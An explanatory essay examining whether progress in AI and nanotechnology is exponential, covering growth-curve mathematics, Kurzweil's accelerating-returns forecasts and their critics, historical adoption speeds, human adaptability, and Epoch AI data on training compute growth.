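# Is progress in AI and nanotechnology exponential, and how much time does it leave to adapt?

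## What does it mean for progress to be exponential?

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period, so it always takes the same time to double. People have long described progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, as exponential. Many conclude that humanity once had a thousand years or so to adjust to a great change, but no longer does with exponential technologies. Whether that follows depends on what is growing and how long it can keep growing, and calling progress exponential doesn't specify either.

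Three authors did much to link the two fields. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule. Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) extended the trend in computer chips to a "law of accelerating returns" for technology in general. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that he feared robots, engineered organisms and nanobots because all of them might copy themselves.

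Joy had two kinds of exponential growth in mind. The first was the improvement of chips. Joy expected electronics built from single molecules to sustain it for another thirty years, making the machines of 2030 about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings, one every eighteen months. The second was replication, in which one machine builds another, the two build two more, and so on. In 2000 there were decades of data on chips but none on self-copying nanobots, so it makes sense to measure progress in AI and nanotechnology separately.

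Nanotechnology in the ordinary sense is also much broader than nanobots. *Nanotechnologies* (2023), the official vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the control of matter mostly at the nanoscale, approximately 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), to exploit properties that depend on size and structure. The limits are deliberately approximate. The lower one excludes single atoms and individual molecules, but graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, counts in practice even though it is thinner than a nanometre. *About Nanotechnology*, from the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, explains that the technology must use the unusual behaviour of matter at that scale, where a material may conduct heat better, for instance, or change colour. Chipmaking counts too. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, described it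 as nanotechnology done from the top down in the *Keynote Transcript* (2003) of his talk *No Exponential is Forever*. The same chips therefore can't be used as independent evidence about both AI and nanotechnology.

Drexler's proposal, molecular manufacturing, is far narrower. It would build products by guiding reactive molecules into place under machine control, and Drexler later called it atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, wrote in notes on Drexler's work that "nanotechnology" now often refers to largely unrelated materials science and device fabrication. Carbon nanotubes and shapes folded from DNA are nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy did not count them as atomically precise manufacturing because they do not let anyone program the manufacture of large-scale objects. A rising count of nanotechnology patents or products is therefore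 very weak evidence about molecular manufacturing.

### Four curves

The curves that matter here differ in how the speed of growth depends on the amount already there.

In linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year, regardless of its current size: x = x₀ + kt, where x₀ is the starting value, k is the yearly gain and t is the time in years.

A quantity grows exponentially when the speed of its growth is proportional to its current size. Each year multiplies it by the same factor g, so after t years a starting amount x₀ becomes x = x₀ · gᵗ.

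Logistic growth begins in the same way, but its relative growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below a ceiling K: x = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · g⁻ᵗ). The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is steepest halfway to the ceiling, at the inflection point, and then flattens. The usual example is an epidemic that runs out of people to infect.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The simplest case is x = x₀ / (1 − t/T), which reaches infinity at the finite date T.

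All four quantities in the table start at 1. The linear one gains 1 a year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The logistic one starts out doubling every year but levels off toward 1,000, and the hyperbolic one approaches infinity as year 12 nears.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
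| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60.2 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 6 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | infinite |

At year 10 the hyperbolic column is still behind the linear column, but two years later its formula has no finite value. Its first doubling takes six years, the next takes three, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within twelve years. Real quantities do not become infinite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, observe that in finite natural systems friction typically slows such growth well before the infinite point, producing an S-curve.

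On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, the linear quantity is a straight line. The exponential stays near zero and then rises steeply, the logistic curve forms an S, and the hyperbola stays near zero for longer and then turns vertical. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. On this chart, the exponential is a straight line, the linear quantity gradually flattens, the logistic curve follows the exponential for a while and then levels off, and the hyperbola bends upward.

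The sharp bend that people see in an exponential on an ordinary chart depends on how far the vertical axis extends, not on an event in the world. When the exponential column is plotted only to year 6, growth seems to take off around year 4, but on a chart that runs to year 12, year 4 looks flat. Logarithmic charts mislead by making large declines look small. Moore plotted the chip industry's revenue on a logarithmic chart, where it grew about 80-fold in 35 years and the slumps looked mild. During such slumps in the mid-1970s and again in the mid-1980s, Intel had to shed a third of its workforce.

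### From growth factor to doubling time

An exponential x₀ · gᵗ has doubled when it equals 2x₀. The starting value cancels, which leaves gᵗ = 2. Taking logarithms gives t · ln g = ln 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / ln g years. A quantity that grows by a factor of 5 per year doubles in 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months.

The doubling-time formula agrees with figures from the chip industry. Moore put the growth of processor performance at about 50 per cent a year and its doubling time at about 20 months. At that growth rate, the formula gives ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.71 years, or 20.5 months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential, as in hyperbolic growth.

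Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in outcome. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Moore first gave the interval as one year, and in 1975 changed it to two. The popular figure of 18 months came from a colleague at Intel, who was talking about processor performance. Over twenty years, a quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of about a million, one that doubles every 18 months by about ten thousand, and one that doubles every two years by about a thousand. Moore later said, in a remark quoted in an Electrochemical Society article, that the name had come to cover almost anything about semiconductors that plots as a straight line on logarithmic paper.

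### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Up to year 4, the logistic and exponential columns in the table agree to within two per cent. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) notes that an exponential generally approximates a logistic curve well while the quantity is far below its ceiling, and that the first stretch of an exponential is itself close to a straight line. The columns agree because at year 4 the logistic quantity has used up only 1.6 per cent of the room beneath its ceiling, so under the logistic formula it is growing only 1.6 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling.

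A forecaster has to work backwards from the data to the ceiling. If the starting value and early growth rate are known exactly, a reading of 60.2 at year 6 implies a ceiling of 1,000, a reading of 63.6 implies a ceiling of 10,000, and a reading of 64 implies no ceiling. A measurement error of six per cent covers this whole range. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the starting value and growth rate from the same data, which makes the ceiling even harder to determine.

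In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook tested this on a computer under generous conditions. The data came from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and the fitting program only had to recover that ceiling from 16 slightly noisy points. The program failed to find an answer when the points stopped at 12 per cent of the ceiling, and again when they stopped at the inflection point. When they reached 88 per cent of the ceiling, its estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated trials. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the data reached 95 per cent of the ceiling. Cook's noise was large relative to the earliest values, which made the test harder. But a reader who replied with 10,000 simulated observations from the early part of the curve could estimate the growth rate precisely and still not the ceiling.

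Epidemics show the same thing in real data. Epidemiologists sometimes model the speed of growth as r · Cᵖ, where C is the number of cases so far and r is a constant (*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, 2026). Growth is exponential if p = 1 and slower if p is smaller. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* applied this model to an outbreak among livestock. With ten days of reports, p could be anywhere from about 0.5, where cases grow as the square of time, to 1. With 20 to 30 days of reports, the estimate settled near 0.6, which is clearly slower than exponential. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size converged only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, too late to forecast the turning point itself.

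Data that don't show where an exponential will level off can't show that it will level off soon, and forecasters have often predicted a ceiling too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about AI forecasts, collects examples. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to level off, and energy forecasts predicted each year that the growth of solar power would stall. There is a similar dispute about curves fitted to AI results. Moore admitted to predicting a limit too early himself. He had once thought that chip features would get no smaller than about one micrometre, and later a quarter of a micrometre, but by 2003 factories were producing them at 90 nanometres.

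A ceiling may also apply to one method and not to the whole field. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, before it levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, the post recommends assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has. This is a sensible but weak default, and knowledge of the actual cause should override it.

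### What is it that grows?

"Progress" can refer to inputs, such as money, chips or published papers. It can also refer to measured performance, such as a computer's speed or an AI model's score on a test, or to effects on the world, such as illnesses cured, work done by fewer people or laws made outdated. People who say that a technology is progressing exponentially usually use a chart of inputs or performance to support a conclusion about effects.

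Even within one industry, the rate of growth depends on which quantity is measured. Over the 35 years in which chip revenue grew 80-fold, Moore estimated that the number of transistors shipped per year grew 300 million-fold. Both grew exponentially, but revenue grew by about 14 per cent a year and doubled in a little over five years, while shipments grew by about 80 per cent a year and doubled in 14 months.

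One quantity can grow exponentially while another that depends on it grows only linearly. In 1999 Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that usefulness rises as the logarithm of technology. If technology is measured by a computer's memory, each doubling adds one step of usefulness, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 512 to 1,024. If memory starts at 1 unit and doubles every two years, then after t years it is T = 2^(t/2), and usefulness is log₂ T = t/2, which is a straight line.

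Swan (2009), in *Classen's law*, applied the rule to talk of runaway technology. Usefulness would grow exponentially only if technology grew as the exponential of an exponential, which Swan thought unlikely given how hard it had been to sustain Moore's law. Transistor counts have since kept growing at an ordinary exponential rate. *Astronomical Scaling* (Groeneveld, 2023), a set of lecture slides on chip design, counts about 50 times as many transistors in a recent iPhone processor as in the 2010 one, which by Claasen's rule is between five and six steps of usefulness.

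The rule is an engineer's rule of thumb, not a measured law, because nobody has a unit of usefulness. One common illustration is that a modern Ford gets people from A to B little better than a Model T, but when a reader of Swan's post objected that how one gets there matters, Swan agreed. The rule also doesn't account for thresholds. A machine that does nine-tenths of a job may be of little use until it can do the last tenth, and then very useful. For AI, Genewein and colleagues write that exponential growth in computing may produce linear growth in what the best models can do, or exponential growth, "or anything in-between".

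Claasen's rule does establish that a claim about effects needs its own evidence, beyond evidence about inputs. The scale of measurement can also mislead. Scores on a percentage test cannot exceed 100, so when they flatten near the top, the limit may lie in the test rather than the technology.

### A thousand years of doubling

A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 500 times in a thousand years, which multiplies it by 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a material stock that began as a single atom and doubled every two years would include all of them after about 530 years. A series of new methods, each following its own S-curve, can carry growth past the limits of any one technique, but the total is still limited by the amount of matter in the universe.

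Economic limits arrive much sooner. Moore once extended the trends in chip revenue and world output until they crossed in 2017, when the chip industry would have been the entire economy. "Clearly that can't happen," he said, adding that such trends tend to fade gradually instead of stopping abruptly. Any fast exponential will therefore stop within centuries, and the question is when.

Slow exponential growth can continue for a thousand years without reaching an absurd size. At 1 per cent a year, a quantity grows about 21,000-fold in that time, which is large but plausible for some things. At 0.1 per cent a year, it takes nearly seven centuries to double and ends the millennium at less than three times its starting size.

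## Did humanity ever have a thousand years to adapt?

In full, the argument about lost time has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A great technological change used to take about a thousand years, which gave people time to adapt.
2. Technology now advances exponentially, so a change of the same size takes far less time.
3. People adapt no faster than they ever did.
4. So people no longer have enough time to adapt.

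Most of the published dispute is about acceleration, but the conclusion also fails if earlier changes did not take a thousand years or if people now adapt faster.

### A million years, a thousand and a hundred

Several well-known writers have said something similar, but to make different points. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought it would speed up progress so much that developments once expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably come within the next century. Vinge expected these events in about twenty years and admitted that he wished he could watch them from "one thousand years remove". This resembles the thousand-year claim, but he was wishing for distance from a future event, not describing how long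 earlier generations had to adapt. He also expected runaway progress only if superhuman intelligence arrived. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

The physicist Stephen Hawking set a thousand-year limit for leaving Earth, not for adapting to technology. According to CBS News' *Stephen Hawking*, he told the Oxford Union in November 2016 that he did not think humanity would "survive another 1,000 years without escaping beyond our fragile planet". In 2017 he cut the limit to a hundred years. The World Economic Forum's *Humanity has 100 years left on Earth, according to Stephen Hawking* lists his reasons as climate change, asteroid strikes, epidemics and overpopulation.

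Hawking's reasoning doesn't depend on acceleration. In January 2016, in remarks reported in BBC's *Hawking*, he said that a low yearly chance of disaster adds up to near certainty over the next thousand or ten thousand years. If the chance is p each year, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A constant risk of 0.3 per cent a year comes to 26 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over a millennium. Hawking was describing a future period in which disaster becomes nearly certain, so his remarks don't show that humanity had a thousand years to adapt in the past, as the argument about adaptation requires.

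The essayist Peter Russell comes closer to the argument's logic in *The Exponential Explosion*. He writes that innovation breeds innovation, lists AI and nanotechnology-based medicine among the advances to come, and expects people and institutions to break down as they fail to adapt. He compares them to a wheel that spins faster and faster until it flies apart, but gives no figure for the rate of change at which a society would break down.

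### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

The best-known figures for the acceleration come from Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technological progress speeds up because people use the tools of one stage to build the next. Progress with any one method follows an S-curve and levels off, but then another method takes over, which he calls a paradigm shift. By his count, computing had already gone through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.

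In Kurzweil's mathematical model, V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a speed proportional to V. W then grows at a speed proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If total spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, W grows at a speed proportional to N × V. The percentage growth rate of W then rises with N, so growth is faster than exponential. As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers. This speed doubled every three years in 1910–1950, every two years in 1950–1966, and about every year by 2001.

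The model has no term for ideas becoming harder to find. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on Kurzweil, cites research by economists at Stanford and MIT on the years from 1971 to 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout, but only because chipmakers kept putting in more money and people. By the end, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. In Kurzweil's terms, knowledge did not keep accumulating in proportion to computing power.

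Kurzweil's most commonly quoted forecast comes from a separate calculation. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress, meaning the rate of paradigm shifts, was doubling every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate".

If one unit is the progress made in a year at the rate of 2000, the rate after t years is 2^(t/10) units a year. Continuous growth over a century then gives (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 units. Kurzweil's figure results from holding the rate constant throughout each decade at the value it should reach only at the end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. His remark that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 calendar years fits the same shortcut, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. With continuous growth, it would take 30 years.

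On the continuous version, the first thousand years' worth of progress takes about 61 years and the second less than ten more. This is the thousand-year claim in numerical form, and it depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time of the rate of progress | Progress in a century, in years at the starting rate | Calendar years to the first thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14,800 | 61 |
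| 15 years | 2,180 | 83 |
| 20 years | 890 | 103 |
| 30 years | 390 | 138 |
| No acceleration | 100 | 1,000 |

Kurzweil's own figure for the past implies a slower doubling. He estimated that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. That fits a steady doubling time of a little under 18 years, which, if it continued, would give the twenty-first century about 1,250 years of progress. Reaching 20,000 would require the acceleration itself to speed up, which Kurzweil believed it did. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he revised the twentieth century's total to 20 years. Bess restates the book's timetable in *Appendix L*, where the same amount of progress would take fourteen years after 2000 and then another seven. The years from 2000 to 2021 would therefore bring twice as much change as the whole twentieth century.

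His figures also cast doubt on the idea that people once had ample time to adapt to great changes. If the entire twentieth century amounted to 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, earlier centuries amounted to much less. On this account, the Middle Ages lasted a thousand years but brought very little that people had to adapt to.

### What a list of milestones can measure

The evidence that paradigm shifts are accelerating is mostly a set of milestones. Kurzweil plotted the major steps in evolution and technology, from the first cells to the computer, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next milestone on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks toward the present.

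Critics object first to the choice of milestones. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that the list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table, the railway and the telegraph, none of which fits the trend. The biological milestones are mostly steps toward human beings, as if evolution had been heading there.

The line can also come from the way people remember history. Suppose someone picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the points lie on a straight line, whatever the events were. People tend to choose events this way because they know recent history in detail and older history in outline. Most can name dozens of people from the last century, a handful from the seventeenth and perhaps nobody from the twelfth.

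Such a chart would have looked the same in other centuries. In a hypothetical example from Veneer Magazine, Benjamin Franklin draws it in the 1700s and concludes that the singularity is happening then. The formula is actually hyperbolic, and it always reaches infinity on the day someone draws the chart.

The writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's case in the essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not to a point of infinity. This answer addresses the question of infinity but doesn't explain why Franklin's chart would have been wrong and a modern one right.

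Kurzweil's better answer to the charge of cherry-picking was that milestones from fifteen different sources showed the same trend. But the physicist Theodore Modis had collected most of those lists. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis 2006) describes his fourteen sets. One came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only one set covered the whole span from the big bang to the internet with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth set was the average of thirteen of the others. Agreement among these lists is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among fifteen independent historians would be.

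Modis thinks the milestones follow a logistic curve and will become less frequent. In an update to his work in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he compared the two forecasts with what had happened. The exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis saw none. The logistic trend puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone. Someone who counts the smartphone or the AI methods of the 2010s as a milestone alongside printing would score the forecasts differently.

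That problem affects every claim about "years of progress", because there is no common unit for comparing an antibiotic with an aeroplane. Kurzweil wrote that there was more advancement in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in the whole of the nineteenth. A contributor to *The Reality Club* (2002), an online discussion among scientists and writers, came to nearly the opposite view, on the grounds that the inventions people would find it hardest to do without for a month were those of the nineteenth century. In *The Case against Future Shock*, Kleiner and Gordon distinguish the rate of change, which is rising, from its impact on human culture, which has arguably held steady since at least the Industrial Revolution.

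Kurzweil argues that growth doesn't stop at the limits of one technology because paradigm shifts carry it from one S-curve to the next. He adds that technology, unlike rabbits in a new habitat, has almost unbounded resources, namely its own growing order and human ingenuity in a changing market. His argument has held for computing for more than a century, but a new method isn't guaranteed to arrive when it is needed. The top speed of human travel rose from the horse to the train, the car, the aeroplane and the rocket, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,938 kilometres per hour on 26 May 1969. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, no one has gone faster since. Kurzweil also expected the resolution of brain scanners that work from outside the skull to keep doubling about every year, but in 2024 it was not appreciably better than in 2000.

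Some long-run acceleration does appear in things that people can count, such as world population, which grew faster than exponentially for about two thousand years. In 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois extended the curve and found, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead of continuing to rise as the curve implied, the growth rate peaked at 2.2 per cent a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023. This shows that acceleration can reverse within a decade, even after lasting two millennia.

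Technology changes faster now than it did in the Middle Ages, but the evidence that overall progress doubles every ten years is poor.

### How long earlier changes took

Farming fits the claim that a great change took a thousand years or more. Other famous examples do not:

| Technology | Early date | Later stage | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Near East, about 9500 BC | Reaches Britain, about 4000 BC | 5,500 |
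| Printing with movable type in Europe | Mainz, about 1450 | Presses in more than 200 towns, 1500 | 50 |
| Steam power | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Level with water power in British industry, about 1830 | 120 |
| Electricity | Edison's New York power station, 1882 | In half of US homes, about 1925 | 43 |
| World Wide Web | Open to the public, 1991 | Half of US adults online, 2000 | 9 |

The end points differ, so the last column is only a rough guide. Printing reached towns all over Europe in fifty years, but most Europeans could not read until centuries later. Half of American adults were online by 2000, but it took until about 2018 for half of the world's people to be online. Even so, every change in the table after farming took far less than a thousand years by any reasonable end point.

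Kurzweil had every reason to stress how slow the past was, but he writes that a paradigm shift took only a century or two by AD 1000, compared with tens of thousands of years for the first tools. If so, by then people had less than a thousand years to adapt to each shift, long before computers existed.

The closest figure to a thousand years in economic history is the doubling time of the world economy in the farming era. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that it was about 900 years, compared with about 15 years in recent times. But most of the growth in the farming era was population growth. A doubling meant roughly twice as many villages living much as before, so it didn't require people to adapt to a great change.

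Farming took five and a half thousand years to cross a continent, but in a particular valley, the arrival of farmers could change how everyone lived within a few generations. Many other changes that people had to cope with were sudden. The Black Death, for example, killed at least a third of Europe's population within about five years, from 1347.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, though lags varied a great deal between countries and technologies. Newer inventions had shorter lags, which supports the view that technology spreads faster than it used to. But the earlier lags were typically several decades, not a thousand years.

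A generation may be a better yardstick than a thousand years. In *A Challenge for Humanity* (2018), the astrophysicist Piet Hut defines a generation as about thirty years, the age difference between parents and children. He argues that farming took thousands of years and printing, trains and aeroplanes each took well over thirty years to permeate society, but that around 2000 technology began to turn over faster than human generations for the first time. He compares this to walking with a cup of coffee, which spills when the time between steps comes close to the time the coffee takes to slosh across the cup.

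The mechanism is plausible. When a change takes longer than a generation, much of the adapting happens as older people keep their habits and their children grow up with new ones. When it takes ten years, the same people have to retrain, perhaps several times. But Hut is probably wrong that this had never happened before. Television was in about 9 per cent of American homes in 1950 and in nearly 90 per cent in 1960. The number of such changes that now overlap may be new, but Hut gives examples rather than a count.

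### Whether slow change was easier

People didn't always adapt well, even to technologies that spread slowly. In many regions, skeletons show that early farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than the hunter-gatherers before them, and this lasted for many generations. The farmers survived and multiplied, so in one sense they had adapted, but few people today would accept that as a standard for adapting to AI.

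Europeans had more than a century to adapt to printing, but two hundred years after its invention they were still fighting over ideas it had helped to spread. Printing helped amplify the religious conflicts that broke out after 1517, and large-scale religious war in central Europe did not end until 1648. Historians disagree about how much the press was to blame.

Industrial poisons show why extra time may not help. Manufacturers began making matches with white phosphorus in 1830, and the fumes rotted the jaws of factory workers. Doctors described the disease in the 1840s, but governments did not widely ban the material until 1912. They were slow because the matches were cheap and the people who got sick had little power, not because the factories were changing too fast for the authorities to follow.

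Burning coal is an even slower case. Russell points out that the founders of the Industrial Revolution knew nothing of atmospheric science. People had well over a century to adapt to the effects of carbon dioxide, but for most of that time hardly anyone knew about them, and later generations who did know burned even more coal.

Slow change helps when adaptation is passive. Hut gives the example of polar bears, which might have evolved to live in a warmer climate over tens or hundreds of thousands of years but cannot do so in a single generation. Human societies can also adapt by noticing a problem, working out its cause and doing something about it. This takes time, but also information and the will to act, and a long delay does little good without them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge writes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can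 run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. His account implies that the speed of adaptation is not fixed.

### Whether people now adapt faster

The fear that people cannot keep up with change goes back at least to the 1960s, when the writer Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" for the disorientation that comes when the future arrives too early. He expected most people to become less and less able to deal rationally with their surroundings. In The Roots of Progress' *Do we get better or worse at adapting to change?*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, quotes Toffler but disputes the fear's assumption that people adapt at a fixed speed. Crawford thinks societies have been getting better at adapting, even relative to the pace of change.

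Crawford pairs older shocks with newer ones. Potato blight in the 1840s killed a million people in Ireland and drove another million to emigrate. Ireland lost a quarter of its population and has still not recovered it. Crawford asks whether any modern event has done comparable damage to a developed country. The world was much less able to respond to influenza in 1918 than to covid in 2020. White phosphorus, which destroyed workers' jaws, stayed in use for more than 80 years. Radium paint, which did the same, came into use on glowing dials in about 1914 and was gone by 1960 or 1970, at most 56 years later.

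The pandemic comparison is the most convincing of these because people in 2020 could respond in ways that no amount of warning would have made possible in 1918. In 1918 doctors did not know which germ caused influenza, and researchers did not isolate the human virus until 1933. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, within weeks of the first reports, and by the end of that year regulators had authorised the first vaccines to pass large trials. The death tolls are less useful for this comparison because the two viruses differed in how many people they killed and whom.

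The famine is weaker evidence about technology than it seems, because a richer and better-governed Ireland could have coped with the same blight using the ships and grain of the time. Ireland in the 1840s was poor, depended on one crop and had a government in London that many historians blame for a miserly response. Food was leaving the country while people starved. The famine still supports Crawford if wealth and government count as part of the capacity to adapt, as they probably should.

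Phosphorus and radium are too few cases to establish a trend. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, after radium paint, but the United States did not end its sale for road vehicles until 1996, 73 years later. That is much closer to the figure for phosphorus than to the one for radium. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Lead lasted longer than radium paint partly because far more people and companies depended on it, and AI is likely to resemble lead in that respect. Crawford says that his list came off the top of his head and may suffer from confirmation bias, and he asks for counterexamples.

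He expects the improvement to be general for two reasons. First, scientists now monitor so many things that they detected the thinning of the ozone layer and forecast its effects before it did widespread harm. Second, people can respond better to problems because news travels at once, transport can move people and supplies anywhere, and factories can switch to making what is needed. Technology supplies much of this, so the progress that speeds up change also helps people cope with it.

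That is enough to reject the premise that people adapt no faster than they ever did. But the argument can still work with a weaker premise, that the capacity to adapt grows more slowly than the pace of change. Suppose the pace doubles every ten years and the capacity every twenty. After sixty years the pace has risen 64-fold and the capacity only eightfold, so there is eight times as much change per unit of capacity. If both double at the same rate, that ratio stays the same. Crawford in effect claims that capacity has so far grown at least as fast as the pace of change. His cases suggest this but can't establish it, because nobody has measured either quantity over a long period.

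Opinions about the future have just as little support. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, a collection of expert views on living with AI, Jaak Tepandi sees little hope that humanity's coping mechanisms will change much in the next few decades. Jim Dator replies, in effect, that humans have been moving toward life in artificial environments for thousands of years, so the protest is nothing new. Toffler, though alarmed, thought that the limits of human adaptation had "yet to be defined".

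Crawford concedes that change may soon outpace humanity's ability to adapt. He thinks this would reverse a historical trend rather than worsen a growing problem. A reversal would still be bad, and past success would offer little protection against it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes seriously the possibility that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. If that happened, detection and response might speed up too, but raising and educating a child would still take about twenty years.

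## How fast is the computing behind AI growing?

The growth of computing is closer to a textbook exponential than anything else in AI, and it is easier to check than most claims about progress because companies have to buy chips, connect power and publish accounts. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, tracks training compute for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The table shows the dashboard's main growth rates and the doubling times they imply.

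| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, in 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

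Researchers typically estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the speed of its chips by their number and by the length of the training run, then adjusting for the time the chips sit idle. Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to the largest models of each period. Among the top five, training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. For notable models in general, it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

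The most recent part of the curve is the least certain because companies no longer publish the details. In a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI says it has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. If growth paused in the most recent year, a single growth rate fitted to all the years since 2020 would change little at first.

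Epoch AI estimates the new computing capacity from AI chips by multiplying estimated sales by each chip's peak performance. This doesn't measure total installed capacity, and some chips are not switched on for months. New capacity grew about 6 times a year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5 times a year since. The doubling time lengthened from under five months to nine, so growth over the whole period was slower than exponential. Epoch AI also finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

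Performance per dollar here is the combined peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter, divided by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent a year for its average growth. Performance per dollar rose 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation are weak evidence for a steady rate, though the average rate is close to the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

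Peak performance can also understate useful capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak performance counts only arithmetic operations, but agents also depend heavily on memory and the links between chips.

### More chips, longer runs, better chips

Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips per run, longer runs and faster chips. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a quarter. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of about 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly,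 because the records for many models are incomplete.

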